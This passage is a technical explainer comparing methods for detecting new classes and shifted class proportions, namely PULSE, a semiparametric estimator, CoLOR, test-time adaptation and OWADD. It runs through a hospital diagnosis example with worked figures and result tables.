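The hospital uses a PU method to estimate p_t(A) and p_t(B) separately, and assigns the remainder, 1 − p_t(A) − p_t(B), to C. To diagnose patients, it trains one classifier to separate A from everything else and another to separate B from everything else. An image gets the label with the higher score if that score is at least 0.5, and is otherwise labelled C. Liu and colleagues trace the estimation step to Sanderson and Scott, who proposed it in 2014.

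The errors add up as the number of known classes grows. Garg and colleagues explain that PU methods tend to overestimate the share of the labelled class, and each overestimate reduces the share left for the new class. Suppose each estimate is 0.4 percentage points too high. With two known diseases, the estimate of C's share is 0.8 points too low, but with 50 it is 20 points too low, so a new disease affecting a fifth of patients would be estimated at zero.

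The labels err in the opposite direction, so the same method can report too few patients with C while labelling too many patients as having it. Suppose an image has a 45% chance of being A, a 45% chance of being B and a 10% chance of being C. Even perfectly calibrated classifiers would score it 0.45 for A and 0.45 for B. Neither score reaches 0.5, so the method labels it C, the least likely of the three.

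### PULSE

Garg and colleagues designed PULSE to replace these k problems with a single one. (The name stands for "Positive and Unlabeled learning post Label Shift Estimation".) If the training images had A and B in the same relative proportions as current patients do, the deployment images would be a mixture of just two things, the training images and C:

p_t(x) = (1 − u) p′_s(x) + u p_t(x|C)

Here u is C's share and p′_s is the training distribution after the correction. This is a single PU problem, regardless of the number of known diseases.

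The hospital first splits its labelled and unlabelled images into a training part and a held-out part, and trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images. It then needs the relative proportions of A and B among current patients. The standard corrections for label shift can't be used because they require knowing which deployment images show a known disease, which is part of what the hospital is trying to find out. PULSE instead estimates each known disease's share separately, as the per-class approach does, but uses the single classifier's scores and keeps only the ratio between the estimates.

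Suppose the true shares are 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, and the estimates are 44% for A and 42% for B. The per-class approach would subtract both from 100%, leaving 14% for C. PULSE rescales the two estimates to sum to 100%. This gives 51% for A and 49% for B, close to the correct even split, because overestimates of similar size largely cancel.

Next the hospital resamples its training images in those proportions and trains a second network, the discriminator, to separate these images from C. The same step estimates u. If the estimate is 18%, the final shares are 0.82 × 0.51 = 42% for A, 40% for B and 18% for C.

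The two networks together then diagnose each patient. If d(x) is the discriminator's probability that an image shows a known disease, s_j(x) is the original classifier's score for disease j, and w(j) is the ratio of j's new relative share to its training share, then

score for known disease j = d(x) × w(j) s_j(x) / Σ_i w(i) s_i(x)

score for C = 1 − d(x)

The original classifier might score an image 0.9 for A. If the discriminator gives it only a 0.3 probability of being any known disease, the combined scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.70 for C.

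An earlier paper, *Open Set Domain Adaptation using Optimal Transport* (Kechaou, Herault and colleagues, 2020), works in the opposite order. It gives each training example some mass and moves that mass onto the deployment examples, keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. Deployment examples that receive almost no mass are treated as unseen and discarded, and a second round of transport then estimates the proportions of the known classes. Because the first round still uses the old proportions, it may reject examples of known classes that have become more common. If B rises from 30% to 70% of patients, its 30% of the mass has to cover more than twice as many images, and some of those images could fall below the rejection threshold.

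### Best bin estimation

PULSE uses best bin estimation twice, first to estimate each known disease's share and then to estimate C's. The previous section's formula for a disease's share took the smallest ratio of an input's frequency in deployment to its frequency within the disease. No two X-rays are identical, so nobody can compute that ratio for a single image. Best bin estimation computes it for all images that score above some threshold, taken as a group.

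Let q_s(c) be the fraction of held-out A images whose A score is at least c, and q_t(c) the fraction of deployment images whose A score is at least c. Apart from sampling error, q_t(c) / q_s(c) is never below A's true share, like the image-by-image ratio, and it equals that share if only A images score at least c.

A very high threshold makes the group purer but leaves few images to count. The method therefore picks the threshold that minimises the ratio plus an allowance for sampling error:

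q_t(c) / q_s(c) + [(1 + γ) / q_s(c)] × [√(log(4/δ) / 2m) + √(log(4/δ) / 2n)]

where m is the number of deployment images and n the number of held-out A images. Garg and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and γ to 0.01. The table uses the shares from the example, with 10,000 deployment images and 2,000 held-out A images.

| Threshold on the A score | A images above it | Deployment images above it | Ratio | Allowance | Total |
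|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 52.0% | 57.8% | 4.9 | 62.7 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 26.4% | 44.0% | 7.4 | 51.4 |
| 0.99 | 20% | 8.1% | 40.7% | 22.2 | 62.9 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 0.4% | 40.0% | 444 | 484 |

The total is lowest at 0.9, so the estimate is 44%. This is four percentage points too high because 3% of B images and 6% of C images also score above 0.9. With a hundred times as much data, the allowances would shrink to a tenth of their size, the method would choose 0.99, and the estimate would be 40.7%.

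### Discarding the least plausible examples

The discriminator is hard to train because the hospital has no images labelled C. The hospital could train a network to distinguish training images from deployment images and hope that the deployment images the network recognises most easily are C. But in the example, 80% of the deployment images show A or B. This training labels them all as new, and a large network can memorise them.

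PULSE uses a loss called conditional value ignoring risk (CVIR), which needs a current estimate of the share of deployment images that show a known disease, say 82%. The hospital ranks 10,000 deployment images by how badly the label "new" fits them, according to the discriminator, and sets aside the worst-fitting 8,200. It then trains the discriminator for one pass, with the resampled training images labelled "known" and the remaining 1,800 deployment images labelled "new". After that it re-estimates the share by best bin estimation, ranks the images again and repeats. The hospital starts with a period of ordinary training because early estimates of the known share are often close to 100%, and using them would mean setting aside nearly all the deployment images.

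Garg and colleagues suggest that this works because of the order in which networks learn. Early in training, a network tends to classify the known-class images hidden in the deployment data as known, and it memorises them as new only later. Discarding these images before then prevents the memorisation. The method's proof covers only a linear classifier and two groups of points with a gap between them, and it takes the true known share as given.

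### What PULSE achieved in 2022

The 2022 experiments used seven datasets of photographs, newsgroup posts, mouse cells, skin diseases and breast tumours. For each dataset, Garg and colleagues chose some classes at random, pooled them into one unseen class and gave the known classes random proportions. They averaged the results over three random seeds. The unseen class was large, ranging from 22% of the deployment data in CIFAR-10 to 64% in the mouse cells.

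| Dataset | Method | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, known | Accuracy, unseen | Error in unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No adaptation | 67.1% | 87.0% | none | none |
| | Domain discriminator | 47.4% | 87.0% | 30.6% | 0.331 |
| | One PU problem per class | 83.6% | 79.4% | 98.9% | 0.036 |
| | PULSE | 86.1% | 91.8% | 88.4% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100 | No adaptation | 46.6% | 66.4% | none | none |
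| | Domain discriminator | 45.8% | 66.5% | 39.1% | 0.046 |
| | One PU problem per class | 36.3% | 22.6% | 99.1% | 0.298 |
| | PULSE | 63.4% | 67.2% | 63.5% | 0.078 |

The per-class approach worked well on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but failed on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, it identified 99.1% of the images from unseen classes, mostly because it labelled nearly every image unseen, and it classified only 22.6% of the images from known classes correctly. Its estimate of the unseen share was also off by almost 30 percentage points. PULSE avoided this failure, but it estimated the unseen share on CIFAR-100 less accurately than the domain discriminator, a single network that separates training data from deployment data without correcting for label shift.

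PULSE's reported overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 is lower than its accuracy on either known or unseen classes, which is impossible if all three figures come from the same predictions. Most likely, the figure for known classes was calculated without the option of answering "unseen". That would also explain why the domain discriminator and the unadapted model have the same figure, 87.0%. If so, PULSE's real accuracy on known CIFAR-10 images was about 85%, still better than the per-class approach.

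On the other five datasets, PULSE raised overall accuracy by at least 7.5 points (skin diseases, from 41.4% to 48.9%) and at most 54 points (mouse cells, from 33.8% to 87.8%). The error in its estimate of the unseen share ranged from 0.043 to 0.061. The largest accuracy gain is less remarkable than it looks, because a model that cannot answer "unseen" can't exceed 36% accuracy when 64% of inputs belong to an unseen class.

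Garg and colleagues report that PULSE also beat several general-purpose methods for unseen classes by 10 to 25 points. Those methods used default settings, including a fixed threshold for deciding that an input belongs to an unseen class. They report that changing the threshold improved these methods, so part of the margin comes from the lack of tuning.

The method depends on an almost pure top bin, meaning that nearly all images above some threshold on the A score really are A, and likewise for every other known disease. Garg and colleagues prove a bound on the total error in the estimated shares. Part of it shrinks as data accumulate. The rest does not:

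Σ_j [1 − p_t(j)] × (fraction of other inputs above j's threshold) / (fraction of class j above it)

For A at the 0.9 threshold, this comes to 0.6 × 0.04 / 0.6, the same four points as before. On CIFAR-10, the top bins were nearly pure when they were small. But if C's images received high A scores as often as A's images did, the estimate for A would be around 60%. Rescaling would not help, because the estimate for B would have no matching error. The team acknowledges that PULSE can fail without a nearly pure top bin.

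### The semiparametric estimator

Liu and colleagues published an alternative method in September 2025 that needs no pure region. It uses the exponential formula from the previous section, which relates every class, including C, to one reference class. The model is "semiparametric" because the exponential part has a fixed form while the reference distribution can take any form.

A simple case shows how this can settle C's share even when C overlaps with A everywhere. Suppose A is the only known disease, and each image has one score that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for A patients. With the score itself as the only feature, the formula permits C to be another bell curve with the same standard deviation and a different mean, μ, and nothing else. If the scores of current patients have mean 0.4 and variance 1.64, then

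uμ = 0.4 and 1 + u(1 − u)μ² = 1.64

and the only solution is a share of u = 20% with μ = 2. If the formula is wrong, so is the answer. Had C's standard deviation really been 1.5, the variance would have been 1.89, and the same equations would have given C 15%.

The actual method fits the whole distribution of the data instead of two summary numbers. It represents the reference distribution by placing a weight on every observed input from both training and deployment. It then uses expectation-maximisation to search for the parameters that make all the data most probable, as Saerens and colleagues did for ordinary label shift, but with a column for C.

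In each round, the current parameters give every deployment image a probability of being A, B or C. An image with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 counts as half an A, a fifth of a B and three tenths of a C. Labelled images count fully towards their own class. A multinomial logistic regression, which most statistical software can fit, uses these counts to update the exponential functions. The average probability of C over the deployment images becomes C's new share. Each round makes the data at least as probable as before, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so Liu and colleagues recommend running it from several starting points.

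This estimator also gives confidence intervals, which PULSE does not. To test whether C's share could be 25%, the hospital fixes the share at that value, refits everything else and checks how much the log-likelihood falls. The 95% interval contains every share for which the log-likelihood falls by at most 1.92. Liu and colleagues believe these are the first valid intervals for open-set label shift.

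The fitted probabilities can also guide the choice of label when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a patient has probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and missing C does five times as much harm as any other mistake. If any other mistake counts as one unit of harm, labelling the patient A has an expected harm of 0.3 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.3, while labelling the patient C has an expected harm of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so C is the better label even though it is the least likely class.

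In simulations with three known classes and an unseen class making up 40% of the data, the new estimator's typical error in the unseen share was 4.0 percentage points, against about 10 for PULSE. Its 95% intervals contained the true shares 93% to 95% of the time, and its labels were right about 71.5% of the time, about seven points more often than PULSE's. But the simulations favoured the new estimator, because the classes were all normal distributions with equal spread, which satisfy the exponential formula exactly and violate PULSE's condition.

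The only test on real data used 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges, with each phone described by 20 features such as memory and weight. The most expensive range served as the unseen class.

| Price range | True share | Semiparametric estimate | 95% interval | PULSE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 20.7% | 18.5% to 23.0% | 11.2% |
| Second | 20% | 18.8% | 16.6% to 21.0% | 13.3% |
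| Third | 20% | 19.1% | 17.0% to 21.4% | 36.8% |
| Highest (unseen) | 40% | 41.4% | 38.7% to 44.2% | 38.8% |

PULSE's estimate for the unseen class was slightly more accurate than the semiparametric classifier's, but PULSE erred on the known classes, estimating the share of the third price range at nearly twice its true value. Across 100 random splits of the unlabelled phones, the semiparametric classifier was right 94.5% of the time and PULSE 78.9%.

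These results are good, but they come from a very tidy problem. The price ranges are ordered and vary along much the same features, so an exponential function of those features probably fits the unseen range well. Such a function is much less certain to fit X-rays of a new disease. Liu and colleagues leave both high-dimensional data and departures from the formula to future work.

### CoLOR

Both PULSE and the semiparametric estimator assume that A and B look the same as before. Chaudhari and colleagues drop that assumption in CoLOR (Constrained Learning for Open-set Recognition), published in December 2025. They instead assume separability, meaning that C looks unlike anything in the training data, and overlap, meaning that known diseases stay within the range the training data cover.

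Suppose A is the only known disease, and 95% of the training images show adults and 5% show children. Current patients are 45% adults with A, 45% children with A and 10% people with C. In the ideal case, PULSE would divide 45% by 95% and estimate that 47% of patients have A and the other 53% have C. A plain domain discriminator does no better. If it flags both children and C as new, it misclassifies 5% of the training images and 45% of the deployment images. If it flags only C, it misclassifies no training images but 90% of the deployment images. With datasets of equal size, flagging the children as well as C therefore produces fewer errors in total.

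CoLOR's learning rule, which builds on work by Wald and Saria, removes that incentive:

minimise the share of training images flagged as new, while flagging at least a share α of the deployment images

If α is 10%, the best solution is to flag exactly the C images, because that flags no training images. The hospital doesn't know the right α, so it tries several. For each, it checks the share of held-out training images that the solution flags, which must stay below 1%. Among the solutions that pass, it chooses the one that flags the most deployment images. An α of 20% would fail because it would require flagging 22% of the children, who make up 5% of the training data, and so 1.1% of the training images.

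Wald and Saria's version trained a separate small model for each candidate α. CoLOR instead trains one large network, once, with a shared set of features, an output for each known class and a separate novelty output for each candidate α. The training loss penalises each novelty output that flags too few deployment images, and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. Chaudhari and colleagues suspect that the shared features also help the network to classify known classes after a shift.

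They also prove that a constrained rule can reach an AUROC above 0.9 where a domain discriminator does worse than chance. The theorem concerns linear models with more parameters than examples. Its conditions imply at least 65,536 deployment examples and a background shift about 2,000 times as large as the signal that marks the new class. The theorem therefore shows that such a gap is possible, but gives little indication of how often one occurs.

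### How CoLOR performed

The experiments used three datasets. In SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, indoor scenes were known and types of outdoor scene served as the unseen class. The mix of subtypes within the known classes changed in both SUN397 and CIFAR-100. In Amazon product reviews, an unseen product category appeared while the balance of positive and negative reviews changed. The unseen class averaged about 7% of the deployment data in SUN397. The averages for the other two datasets were 7% and 16%, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which dataset.

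AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is more informative here than AUROC. Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC however rare the unseen class is, but its AUPRC is only the unseen class's share of the data.

| Dataset | Measure | CoLOR | Domain discriminator | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| | AUPRC | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
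| | AUPRC | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Amazon reviews | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| | AUPRC | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

CoLOR's lead is large on SUN397 and modest elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, the novelty score ARPL, which uses no deployment data, almost matched CoLOR's AUROC, with 0.76. On the reviews, the PU method uPU came close to CoLOR on both measures, with 0.76 and 0.51. A third measure, OSCR, combines the detection of unseen inputs with accuracy on known ones. CoLOR had the highest OSCR on SUN397 (0.81), tied for first on the reviews, and scored below PULSE on CIFAR-100 (0.59 against 0.62).

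Chaudhari and colleagues repeated the SUN397 experiment without background shift, so that the known classes no longer changed in appearance. The domain discriminator's AUPRC rose from 0.54 to 1.00, which means the shift accounts for its whole deficit. CoLOR scored 0.99. PULSE rose only from 0.15 to 0.20, so something other than the shift kept its score low. The small size of the unseen class is a plausible cause, since the 2022 experiments had used shares of 22% and above.

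On SUN397, CoLOR was clearly ahead of the other methods when the unseen share was below 20%, but they caught up above 30%. This matters for a hospital, which would want to notice C long before it affected a third of patients. Better image features also narrow the gap. Accuracy on the known classes ranged from 0.70 to 0.85 across methods with features from an older network. All but one method scored 0.97 or 0.98 when the features came from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions.

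Even with the 1% limit, many of the flagged patients can be false alarms when C is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have C, and CoLOR flags all of them along with 1% of everyone else. Then 99 of the 199 flagged patients have a known disease. There could be more false alarms if types of patients that used to be rare have become common.

### Choosing between them

The four methods have different requirements, but all need the labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled deployment data, so none can be used to assess the first patient with C on arrival.

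| Method | How known classes may change | What the unseen class must be like | What else it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One PU problem per class | Proportions only | Leaves each known class some inputs of its own | A PU classifier for each known class | All shares; labels that include "unseen" |
| PULSE | Proportions only | The same, with nearly pure top bins | One classifier and one discriminator | All shares; labels that include "unseen" |
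| Semiparametric estimator | Proportions only | Fits the exponential formula; share above zero | Features chosen in advance | All shares with intervals; a probability for each class |
| CoLOR | Proportions and appearance, within the range of the training data | Unlike anything in the training data | A limit on false flags and a list of candidate shares | Labels that include "unseen"; the share flagged, but no known-class proportions |

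The two newer methods have not been compared in an experiment, since neither paper includes the other's method. For a small table of measurements with stable known classes, the semiparametric estimator seems better, mainly because of its intervals. For images whose known classes have probably changed, the evidence for CoLOR is stronger, but the hospital would still need another way to tell whether B had become more common than A.

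The methods also behave differently when C hasn't arrived. A pipeline has to recognise this case before it corrects for label shift. If only the proportions have changed and PULSE has estimated them well, the resampled training images match the deployment images. The ratio in best bin estimation is then about 100% at every threshold, and PULSE correctly reports almost no C. The semiparametric estimator's theory assumes that C's share is above zero, so its interval can't be used to test whether C is present.

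CoLOR could report an unseen class when none is present. Suppose half of current patients are adults with A, half are children with A, and nobody has C. If children made up 5% of the training data, the 1% limit allows CoLOR to flag up to a fifth of them, and it could then report that 10% of current patients have a new disease. The same would happen if the children were instead patients with B, a rare known disease that had become common. The main experiments in all three papers always include an unseen class, so they don't measure how often this error occurs.

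## Choosing the repair after an alarm

If B has become more common, the hospital only needs to reweight the classifier's scores. If C has arrived, the classifier should abstain on unfamiliar images, passing them to a doctor instead of labelling them. The doctors' diagnoses become new labels, and once there are enough, the hospital can train a classifier with an output for C.

A third option, test-time adaptation, does not require a diagnosis of the cause. It updates the model on unlabelled inputs while the model is in use, usually by making it more confident in its own predictions.

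| What has changed | Reweight the scores | Abstain, collect labels, add a class | Make the model more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is more common | The right repair | Costs doctors' time, but the labels reveal the new proportions | Leaves the old proportions in place and can make the model favour a few classes |
| C has arrived | Counts C patients as A or B and changes other patients' diagnoses | The right repair | Makes the model surer of its wrong labels for C |
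| Both | Uses the wrong ratios | Deals with C but leaves the scores for A and B out of date | Combines both problems |

An unnecessary round of labelling does much less harm than a mistaken correction. Suppose B has risen to 70% of patients, C hasn't appeared, and doctors label 200 random recent images. They lose a few hours, but they can estimate B's share to within about six percentage points, which is accurate enough for reweighting. If C had reached 1% of patients, the sample would have had an 87% chance of including at least one case. So a hospital that can't tell which change has occurred should probably collect labels before it corrects anything.

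Adding a class is riskier. If a pipeline automatically creates a new class from flagged images that are really unusual cases of B, the new classifier will label some patients who have B as having a new disease.

### The order when both have happened

Suppose the training images were half A and half B, and current patients are 24% A, 56% B and 20% C. Among patients with known diseases, A's share has fallen from 50% to 30%. The earlier classifier labels 90% of A images, 20% of B images and 95% of C images as A, so it now labels 51.8% of all images as A. If the hospital corrects for proportions first, the standard equation gives A a share of 45%, which is so close to the training share of 50% that the correction barely changes the scores.

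Now suppose the hospital first uses a novelty score to abstain on 80% of C images and 5% of A and B images. C makes up only 5% of the remaining images, and the same equation gives A a share of 34%, which is still too high but much closer to 30%. If the hospital abstains more often on B images than on A images, it can measure both rates on held-out labelled images and correct for the difference.

Correcting the scores first can also make images of C harder to recognise as novel. An image of C might score 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The right correction for a 30/70 split between A and B changes these scores to 0.3 and 0.7. If the novelty score is one minus the highest score, it falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so the image looks more familiar. The hospital should therefore compute novelty from the original scores.

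The sequence is then to set some images aside by abstaining on them, estimate the class proportions from the remaining images, reweight the scores of those remaining images, and get labels for the ones set aside. PULSE could replace the first three steps if its assumptions hold, and CoLOR could replace only the first. Adding the new output comes last because it needs patients diagnosed with C. Once the training data include them, C is a known class, and reweighting can correct for later changes in its share.

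### What minimising entropy does to one image

Researchers developed test-time adaptation mainly for covariate shift, such as blurred images or a new scanner. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), which studies when to request labels on a limited budget, gives the usual reasoning. Many such shifts lower a model's confidence without changing its predicted class, so restoring confidence should help.

The standard measure of confidence is entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same score:

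H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Tent, a widely used method from 2021, adjusts a small set of scaling parameters in the network to lower the average entropy of its predictions on each incoming batch.

Suppose a classifier with three known classes scores an image (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Its entropy is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10. The update changes each class's raw score in proportion to

p_i (log p_i + H)

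which is +0.17 for the top class, −0.05 for the second and −0.12 for the third. Applying these changes directly to the image's raw scores gives (0.56, 0.27, 0.17). After five such steps the scores are about (0.88, 0.07, 0.05), and they continue towards (1, 0, 0). In a real network, the update changes parameters that all images share, so it also affects other images.

This is an improvement if the image belongs to the top class. If it belongs to no known class, all three labels are wrong and the least misleading scores would be a third each, but the update moves the scores away from that. It also makes the image harder to detect as unknown, because one minus the highest score falls from 0.5 to 0.12. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) describes a similar problem for images with several correct labels, where the update raises the top score and lowers the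 scores of the other correct labels.

Minimising entropy is also the wrong repair for label shift. The classifier gave the patient with the shadow a score of 0.54 for A, but after the proportions swapped, B was the better guess. Lowering the entropy would make the classifier more confident in A.

### When changed proportions disrupt adaptation

A change in proportions can also damage the adapted model, partly through batch normalisation. Many networks include this step, which subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Test-time methods often compute both from the current batch. Suppose a feature equals 0 in class A images and 10 in class B images. In a balanced batch, the mean and standard deviation are both 5, so class A images get −1 and class B images get +1. If 90% of the batch is class B, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 3, so class A images get −3 and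 class B images get only +0.33. The rest of the network then receives a much less distinctive value for class B, although the images are the same.

*Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) demonstrated this effect using only images from the training distribution, so only the mix of classes differed. Images of people split into two clusters, depending on which batch statistics the network used. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) warns that label shift sometimes makes this kind of adaptation fail catastrophically. Its method adapts only some of the network's features, because later layers and certain individual features are more sensitive to class.

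Other kinds of normalisation don't depend on the rest of the batch. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found them more stable, but networks that use them can still collapse, assigning every image to one class. Minimising entropy permits this because a model that is certain every image belongs to the same class has zero entropy. According to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), collapse begins when a shift merges the network's clusters for different classes. The update then treats the merged cluster as a single dominant class and compresses it further.

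*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) tested adaptation on a stream of images from ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with added noise, blur and other corruptions. At any time, 50 classes supplied 84% of the images, and those classes changed with each type of corruption. With fast adaptation, a model that learned from its own predictions collapsed in two of three runs, and its average error was 86.8%.

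The SCALAR method adjusts the predicted labels over a window of recent images to match a chosen set of class proportions. The classes in this stream were not equally common, but aiming for equal proportions still cut the error to 48.1%, and aiming for the true proportions cut it to 46.1%. With slow adaptation, where the original model was already stable, aiming for equal proportions raised the error from 47.5% to 49.1%.

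These images were corrupted as well as unevenly distributed, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of proportions alone. A milder imbalance may do little harm. *FRET* (2025) tested several methods on corrupted photographs from CIFAR-100, with the most common class ten times as frequent as the rarest. Tent's accuracy was 50.8% on a balanced set and 50.1% on the imbalanced one. A model that didn't adapt dropped by about the same amount, from 31.0% to 30.4%. EATA, which learns only from images that pass its reliability test, lost nearly three percentage points. A modest seasonal change in a hospital is therefore unlikely to cause a collapse, though a day on which almost every patient has B might.

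### Open-set test-time adaptation

Open-set versions of test-time adaptation try to separate unseen classes from known ones before updating the model. Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced UniEnt, which later papers commonly use for comparison. It measures how closely each image's features resemble a typical example of any known class, according to the original model. It then fits two bell curves to these similarities and assigns each image to the more likely curve. The update minimises

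average entropy of "known" images − λ₁ × average entropy of "unseen" images − λ₂ × entropy of the average scores

If the image with scores (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) falls in the unseen group, the update now pushes its scores towards being equal. The last term discourages collapse by rewarding an even spread of predictions across the classes.

Gao and colleagues mixed corrupted CIFAR photographs with an equal number of corrupted images of house numbers, which served as the unseen classes. On the ten-class version of CIFAR, adding UniEnt to Tent raised accuracy on known classes from 79.4% to 84.3% and the AUROC for detecting unseen classes from 0.65 to 0.92. On the hundred-class version, adding UniEnt to EATA raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.93 but lowered known-class accuracy by 0.9 points.

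Such a method depends heavily on how well it splits the images. In *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2025) mixed corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs with pictures of textures and found that UniEnt treated more than half of the known-class images as unseen. Its update therefore trained the model to be unsure about images it should have recognised. They attribute the errors to using the original model to split the images, because it had not been trained on corrupted ones.

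Using the adapting model's own confidence worked well for about 300 batches, but then errors built up. A slowly changing average of the model's past versions was steadier but lagged behind each new type of corruption. Lee and colleagues therefore combine the two. An image counts as unseen only if both models are unsure about it, and if only the adapting model is unsure, the update ignores the image. The final predictions combine the outputs of these two models and the original one. On the same mixture of photographs and textures, the method reached a known-class accuracy of 62.8% and an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 57.0% and 0.74 for UniEnt.

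*Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an entropy threshold can separate images of known classes from images of unseen ones. Even the best threshold, chosen using the true answers, put only 76% of images in the right group on CIFAR-10 and 67% on ImageNet, so an update that relies on such a threshold will always treat some images wrongly.

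Their method, ROSETTA, is designed to limit the damage. They observe that minimising entropy lengthens the network's feature vectors for all images, known or unseen, which makes the network more confident about all of them. ROSETTA instead turns the vectors of apparently known images towards the typical vector for their predicted class, and shortens the vectors of apparently unseen ones. In a test on CIFAR-10, adding the shortening step raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.94 but lowered known-class accuracy by 1.3 points, so the two goals still conflict, though less than before.

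In *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) propose UAPA, which splits images using both their similarity to known classes and a measure of the current model's uncertainty. They also reran ROSETTA and got a very different result.

| Method | Tested by | Known accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Unseen AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Known accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Unseen AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
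|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEnt | Zhao and colleagues | 84.3% | 0.92 | 59.1% | 0.89 |
| ROSETTA | Zhao and colleagues | 84.3% | 0.94 | 59.4% | 0.92 |
| UniEnt | Hu and colleagues | 84.3% | 0.92 | 59.0% | 0.88 |
| ROSETTA | Hu and colleagues | 84.9% | 0.85 | 59.5% | 0.87 |
| UAPA | Hu and colleagues | 84.5% | 0.96 | 60.1% | 0.93 |

UniEnt's results are nearly the same in both papers, but ROSETTA's AUROC on CIFAR-10 differs by nine points, far more than its original lead over UniEnt. Settings or implementation may explain the gap. Either way, small differences between these methods don't justify choosing one over another.

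### The cost of abstaining

The known-class accuracies in the table overstate how well the methods would work in a hospital, because they score the predicted class even when the method would have rejected the image. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) let each method reject images using its own filter. On CIFAR-10 mixed with house numbers, UniEnt rejected 77.0% of unseen images, but its accuracy on known images fell from 84.7% to 68.5%. Tent has no filter, so it rejected nothing and its accuracy on known images stayed at 85.3%.

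Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, also count a known image as correct only if the method accepts it and gives it the right label. When they combined accuracy on known and unseen images into one score, UniEnt did worse than Tent in 16 of 19 dataset pairings. The comparison somewhat favours Tent, because they gave Tent the filter from their own method, ReNC. ReNC had the best combined score throughout, but it too has a drawback. With CIFAR-100 as the known images and house numbers as the unseen ones, compared with the unadapted model, it raised known-class accuracy from 26% to 41% but lowered the share of unseen images rejected from 92% to 78%.

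Most of these experiments use as many images from unseen classes as from known ones. Li and Shelhamer varied that proportion on ImageNet-C, using photographs of objects outside its 1,000 classes.

| Method | Known accuracy, 25% unseen | 50% unseen | 75% unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Tent | 7.2% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| UniEnt | 36.7% | 35.5% | 32.4% |
| OSTTA, which ignores images whose confidence falls after an update | 40.1% | 38.3% | 35.0% |

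Tent was worse than no adaptation at every share of unseen images. UniEnt and OSTTA still improved accuracy, but less as unseen images became more common. None of the four detected unseen images much better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.54. A different kind of network, a vision transformer with layer normalisation, did better when adapted with SAR. Its accuracy stayed between 54% and 56%, and its AUROC was about 0.7. The smallest share of unseen images was 25%, so the experiment provides little evidence about a disease that affects one patient in a hundred.

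In the same study, the open-set method UniEnt was less accurate than Tent when there was no unseen class, scoring 83.8% against Tent's 87.9% on CIFAR-10 photographs alone. This is probably because a mixture of two bell curves usually divides a batch into two groups, even if every image belongs to a known class.

UniEnt, ROSETTA, UAPA and ReNC would also be a poor repair for a large rise in B, because they all include a term that rewards predicting the classes in equal proportions. If 90% of patients had B, that term would push the predictions for some of their images towards A. Before using any of these methods, a hospital would need to remove the term or replace the equal proportions with an estimate of the current ones.

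### OWADD: one model updates, the other stays fixed

Two systems from 2026 are designed to identify the cause of a change before responding to it. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) presents OWADD, which uses two autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses an input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them, usually with larger errors when the input is unlike its training data. The two autoencoders start out identical, trained without labels on the first batch of data.

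OWADD uses the updating copy to raise alarms. For each new batch, it runs 15 statistical tests, each comparing 30 recent errors with 30 older ones. If the recent errors are significantly larger in at least five tests, OWADD raises an alarm and retrains the updating copy on the current batch so that it can detect the next change.

The fixed copy is for detecting new classes. It flags any input whose error would have been unusual in the first batch, and it changes only when someone confirms that a new class has appeared. A single autoencoder couldn't do both jobs well, because retraining it after C's arrival would teach it to rebuild C images, so it would no longer flag them.

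The alarm doesn't identify the cause, since Komorniczak counts a new class as a kind of drift. A larger share of B images could also trigger it if they are harder to rebuild than A images. If they are easier to rebuild, a larger share would lower the average error, which the tests would miss because they detect only increases. The evidence for a new class therefore has to come from the fixed copy.

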